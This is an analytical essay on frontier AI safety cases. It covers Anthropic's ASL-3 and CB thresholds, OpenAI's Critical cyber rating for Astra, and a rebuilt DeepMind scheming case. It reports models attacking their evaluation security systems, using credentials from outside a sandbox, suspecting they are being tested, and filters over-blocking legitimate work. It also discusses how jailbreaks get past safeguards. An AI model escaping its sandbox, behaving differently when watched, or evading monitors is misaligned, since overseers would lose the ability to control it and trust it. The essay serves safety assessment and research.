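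The method treats defeaters as independent, and Barrett and colleagues want it extended to those that are not. One doubt may become irrelevant once another proves sound, and a single experiment may settle several. For example, fine-tuning the model on good demonstrations and running it with a larger budget could answer doubts about poor elicitation for every threat model at once. A team that scored each doubt separately would count all the resources the experiment needs each time and might rank it last. It would do better to score the experiment once, against all the doubts it could settle.

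## What developers did when they could no longer claim inability

Settling defeaters takes time, and a developer with a finished model may not want to wait. From 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this delay by no longer claiming that a new model could not cause a given harm. They said they could not rule it out and released the model with stronger safeguards. In the water-plant example, the developer would leave the doubts about its 40 puzzles unresolved and block questions about industrial controllers.

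### Claude Opus 4 and the missing margin

According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to strengthen a model's protections if the model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore had to act even when it was unsure whether a model had reached the threshold.

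Anthropic judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the model had improved on proxy tasks for biological weapons, so Anthropic prepared the next tier of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before it knew whether it would need them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not determined whether the model could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

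Anthropic had also run an uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no such trial at the other six companies it compared.

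*Claude 4*, an online primer on the models, gives average scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was 2.8 times, or a score of about 70%. Opus 4 was under the limit, but Anthropic considered the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70 times, and Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to it.

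The inability argument failed at the safety margin. Each score had an uncertainty of 13 percentage points in either direction, so the true uplift could have been anywhere from 1.3 times (50 / 38) to 6.3 times (76 / 12). The measured value of 2.53 was therefore little evidence that the true value was below 2.8. Anthropic concluded, in a passage that Ho and Berg quote, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

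Anthropic still relied in part on inability arguments for Opus 4. It determined that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections, which is an inability claim about a more serious level of capability. It also said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold for them.

### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as High under its Preparedness Framework without having established that they had reached that level. It did so for biology in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which carries out multi-step tasks on a computer for its user, and for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

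In biology the weak point was probably the step from proxy tasks to real harm, because the high scores leading models now got on written tests proved neither danger nor safety. In *Path to Astra* (2026), its later account of the cyber decision, OpenAI says it treated the February model as High but does not identify the test or assumption that failed.

OpenAI could take this precaution because it ran both models on its own servers. It did not have that option with the open-weight gpt-oss models, which it released a few weeks after ChatGPT agent. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to claim inability for open-weight models.

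### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
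- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, in effect claiming that they lacked Critical capabilities. Astra's preliminary results were too strong for OpenAI to make the same claim about it. Because a model with this much hacking skill could also do damage before release, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary.

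By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, but OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training. The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

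Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

In August OpenAI faced an undercutting defeater, because its tests no longer supported the claim that Astra was below Critical. In September it faced a rebutting defeater, because Astra had done what the claim said it could not do. Better elicitation or a better human baseline might have restored the earlier claims about Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, but no such improvement could restore the claim about Astra.

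### Novel weapons

By September 2026, Anthropic no longer claimed that its strongest models were incapable of helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for that capability, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic's argument about Opus 5.5 depends on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from it across the tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts.

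An argument from specific weaknesses can be stronger than one from a low total score, because reviewers can ask whether a dangerous model could have the same weakness. Here the answer depends on who uses the model, since a team of biologists might supply the judgement it lacks. Anthropic's current threshold excludes much of that case because it requires the model to be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, that this threshold is strictly harder to reach than the earlier one, which was about significantly helping threat actors. He adds that Anthropic's policy describes the change as a revision, while the system card describes it as a clarification.

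Anthropic made the same claim again in November for Claude Mythos 5.2, this time supported by a newer and more detailed test. Mowshowitz quotes the test's results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements.

- Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.
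- In the virus scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion that the model cannot replace a leading specialist, but the time saved is harder to dismiss. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about 7.5 times faster. Under the earlier wording, a reviewer could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion.

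Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. He complains that Anthropic did not say what result would have changed its conclusion, and he doubts that its method would detect a decisive improvement in advance. The method could therefore misjudge the next model even though its judgement of this one was correct.

### The twofold speed-up

The other main inability claim in the Opus 5.5 card concerns AI research. Anthropic says the model is far from replacing its research scientists and engineers and that internal measures do not show a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. It adds that external testing produced consistent findings, though the card's summary gives no figures.

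In November, a few days before Mowshowitz's review, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports the estimate as about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3 times. The central figure is just below Anthropic's threshold of two, and the upper figure is well above it.

Anthropic has a partial defence. Its threshold requires the speed-up to be sustained, and METR's estimate concerned a later internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. But Mowshowitz considers Models 3 and 4 reasonably close, and thinks Anthropic could not confidently deny the acceleration after METR's report.

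Opus 4's uplift was 90% of the limit (2.53 / 2.8), and Anthropic decided that it could not rule out danger. METR's central estimate is 95% of the research threshold (1.9 / 2). By the same May 2025 standard, Anthropic would be unable to rule out that it has crossed the threshold. But the company had changed its policy in the meantime. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the 2026 version puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

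That change makes sense where tests no longer distinguish one model from the next. But it also removes the rule that doubt counts against the developer, so a reviewer disputing the result has to challenge a broad judgement instead of pointing to a missing margin.

### Inability as one claim among several

Anthropic's wording has also become more cautious about other dangers. It sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, although the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported in the card. This is a weaker claim than inability, and its strength depends on how thoroughly Anthropic looked.

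Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument about misalignment with eight main claims. The first, "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", resembles DeepMind's claim about stealth. Others include that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely and that the company would probably limit the harm if it occurred, so the conclusion doesn't depend on inability alone.

Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Reviewers had raised all three as defeaters against earlier inability arguments. Anthropic has accepted them as open doubts, much as the Assurance 2.0 method requires, and supports the conclusion in other ways.

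The doubts affected Anthropic's rating of alignment risk. In July the company rated the risk for Opus 5 as very low. On 1 September, in the card for Mythos 5.1, it cited increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Later that month it rated the risk for Opus 5.5 as low.

### DeepMind's case rebuilt for a robot company

Stephen Barrett, who led the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case, returned to it in August 2026 with Robin Bloomfield and others. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they tested a method for showing that the people who approve an AI deployment understand it well enough. Their main example was RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots to work beside people in places such as car factories. It wants to write its software with a coding agent based on Gemini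 2.5.

Four people worked on the trial for 12 weeks, with a team leader and Bloomfield, who developed the method. They began by asking whether RobotCorp could use DeepMind's case as a ready-made part of its own case. Barrett and colleagues found three obstacles. DeepMind had made its claim for Google's internal use and assumed Google's oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. The claim ruled out only harm far larger than most customers would accept. Several defeaters in DeepMind's case also remained open.

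RobotCorp's stricter top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. To support the part about scheming through the robots' software, the team kept DeepMind's inability argument as one branch and added two others, one for physical limits on the robots and one for checks on the agent's code.

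They then listed 18 defeaters with a status and a severity for each:

| Part of the case | Defeaters | Settled | Rated high | The high-rated doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 11 | 0 | 3 | The model may recognise tests; both ability claims rest on the same kind of test; scaffolding and memory may add stealth |
| Safeguards | 4 | 1 | 2 | The agent may act faster than overseers can respond; the checks may fail for a shared reason |
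| Case as a whole | 3 | 0 | 1 | Employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they use the agent |

The settled defeater was an objection to DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI agents as on people. The team withdrew the assumption rather than refuting the defeater, and replaced it with requirements for stricter checks.

Another inability defeater, which they class as structural, is that an AI may use strategies with no human equivalent, so comparing it with human skill could understate the danger. They had no better threshold to offer. They also tested whether any of four DeepMind simplifications, including the idea that human and AI stealth are equivalent, was close enough to the truth to be useful despite being inaccurate, and found that none was.

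Barrett and colleagues say that many of the defeaters would defeat an inability argument on its own but matter less in a case that relies on safeguards. They conclude that there is "a strong case for removing the inability related branch", and expect to drop it from any later version. Keeping an argument they elsewhere call flawed also makes their case less coherent.

Their verdict is not independent of the 2026 review, since Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both. A reader could also object that a weak inability claim is better than none. Suppose, using invented figures, that the safeguards would fail to stop a capable, scheming agent once in 5,000 times. A 50% chance that the agent lacks the necessary ability would reduce the combined risk to 1 in 10,000. But this reduction only helps if the 50% is reliable, and if poor testing has hidden the agent's ability, the real chance that it lacks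 that ability could be close to zero.

### The evidence the rebuilt case still lacks

Early in the trial, the team decided that they could not show that the coding agent was safe to deploy, so they changed the decision that RobotCorp's case had to support. The company would now decide whether to pay to develop the safeguards and collect evidence about them. The evidence listed for the code checks is still "to be gathered", and the team could not assess its strength.

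The numerical target has gaps as well. Barrett and colleagues divide the 1 in 10,000 as follows:

| Source of harm | Share of the allowed risk | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Developed in part |

The trial therefore covered only a quarter of the allowed risk. The claim about harm through the robots' software uses all of that quarter (1 in 40,000), leaving nothing for direct attacks by the agent on the company's own systems. The team say they have not yet set those shares. They also list the lack of a derivation for the overall target of 1 in 10,000 as an open defeater.

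These gaps are reasonable in a trial of a method, and the team had little time. But they make the paper better evidence against the inability branch than for the safeguards that replace it.

Barrett and colleagues argue that a true inability argument, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to companies that build on a frontier model because it would hold wherever they used it. They expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable systems and know of no case based on a model's good behaviour that could replace them. Each customer then has to design and justify its own safeguards. Barrett and colleagues want developers to give these customers the conditions under which a model is safe to use, its known failure modes, and test results for judging how strong their safeguards need to be.

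A customer would also have to repeat part of this work after any update to the model, because RobotCorp's case covers a particular combination of model version, scaffolding and permissions. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that companies often build on models that a supplier can update without notice.

### What a claim about safeguards has to prove

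If a developer adds safeguards as a precaution, and these would stop even a fully capable model from causing harm, it no longer matters whether 40 puzzles resemble a water plant or whether the pass mark should have been 8 or 18. Mistakes are also less serious, because unneeded safeguards inconvenience users, whereas wrongly claiming inability may mean releasing a dangerous model without protection.

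But the developer then has to show that its safeguards work, and that argument has some of the same weaknesses. For Opus 4, Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Its new filters at first covered only biological weapons, and it did not aim to stop people from extracting single, widely available facts. Choosing this scope again required deciding which routes to harm mattered.

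Anthropic had red-teamers test the filters and also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. They found a small number of potentially effective ones, and Anthropic says it has identified ways to fix them. A search that finds no more jailbreaks is weak evidence that none exist, for the same reason that a model's failure on a hacking test is weak evidence that it cannot hack.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent and refusals were the only safeguard, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds filters and monitoring that may catch an attacker after a few tries. The argument for release therefore depends on how well these safeguards work together, and on whether one method could defeat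 several of them at once.

Tests of a model's behaviour can also mislead. OpenAI placed models in simulated hacking tasks where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Anthropic ran a comparable test on Mythos 5.2, using more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

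These are large improvements if the models behave the same way outside evaluations. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Doubts about evaluation awareness now concern the model's conduct rather than its abilities.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate work, which gives developers a reason to relax them. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these include work unrelated to cybersecurity. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work in areas such as virology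 and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor.

Fewer blocks may mean the filters are more accurate, and Anthropic says its filters on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. It has also tightened safeguards elsewhere, temporarily widening the safety margin against jailbreaks for Opus 5.5. But outsiders need to know how many dangerous requests get through, and they can't learn that from a fall in the number of blocked requests.

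By the end of November, Anthropic was taking precautions before it had a model to test. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company postponed initial training of its next generation of models from November to January 2027 at the earliest, to improve its protection of model weights and its alignment standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted the decision.

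Developers who rely on safeguards still need capability tests, because the results determine how strong the safeguards must be. Anthropic gave Opus 4 ASL-3 protections because it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, and it gave Opus 5.5 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 after deciding that the model had not reached CB-2. If poor elicitation hid some of a model's ability, the model would still have safeguards, but they might be ones meant for a weaker model.
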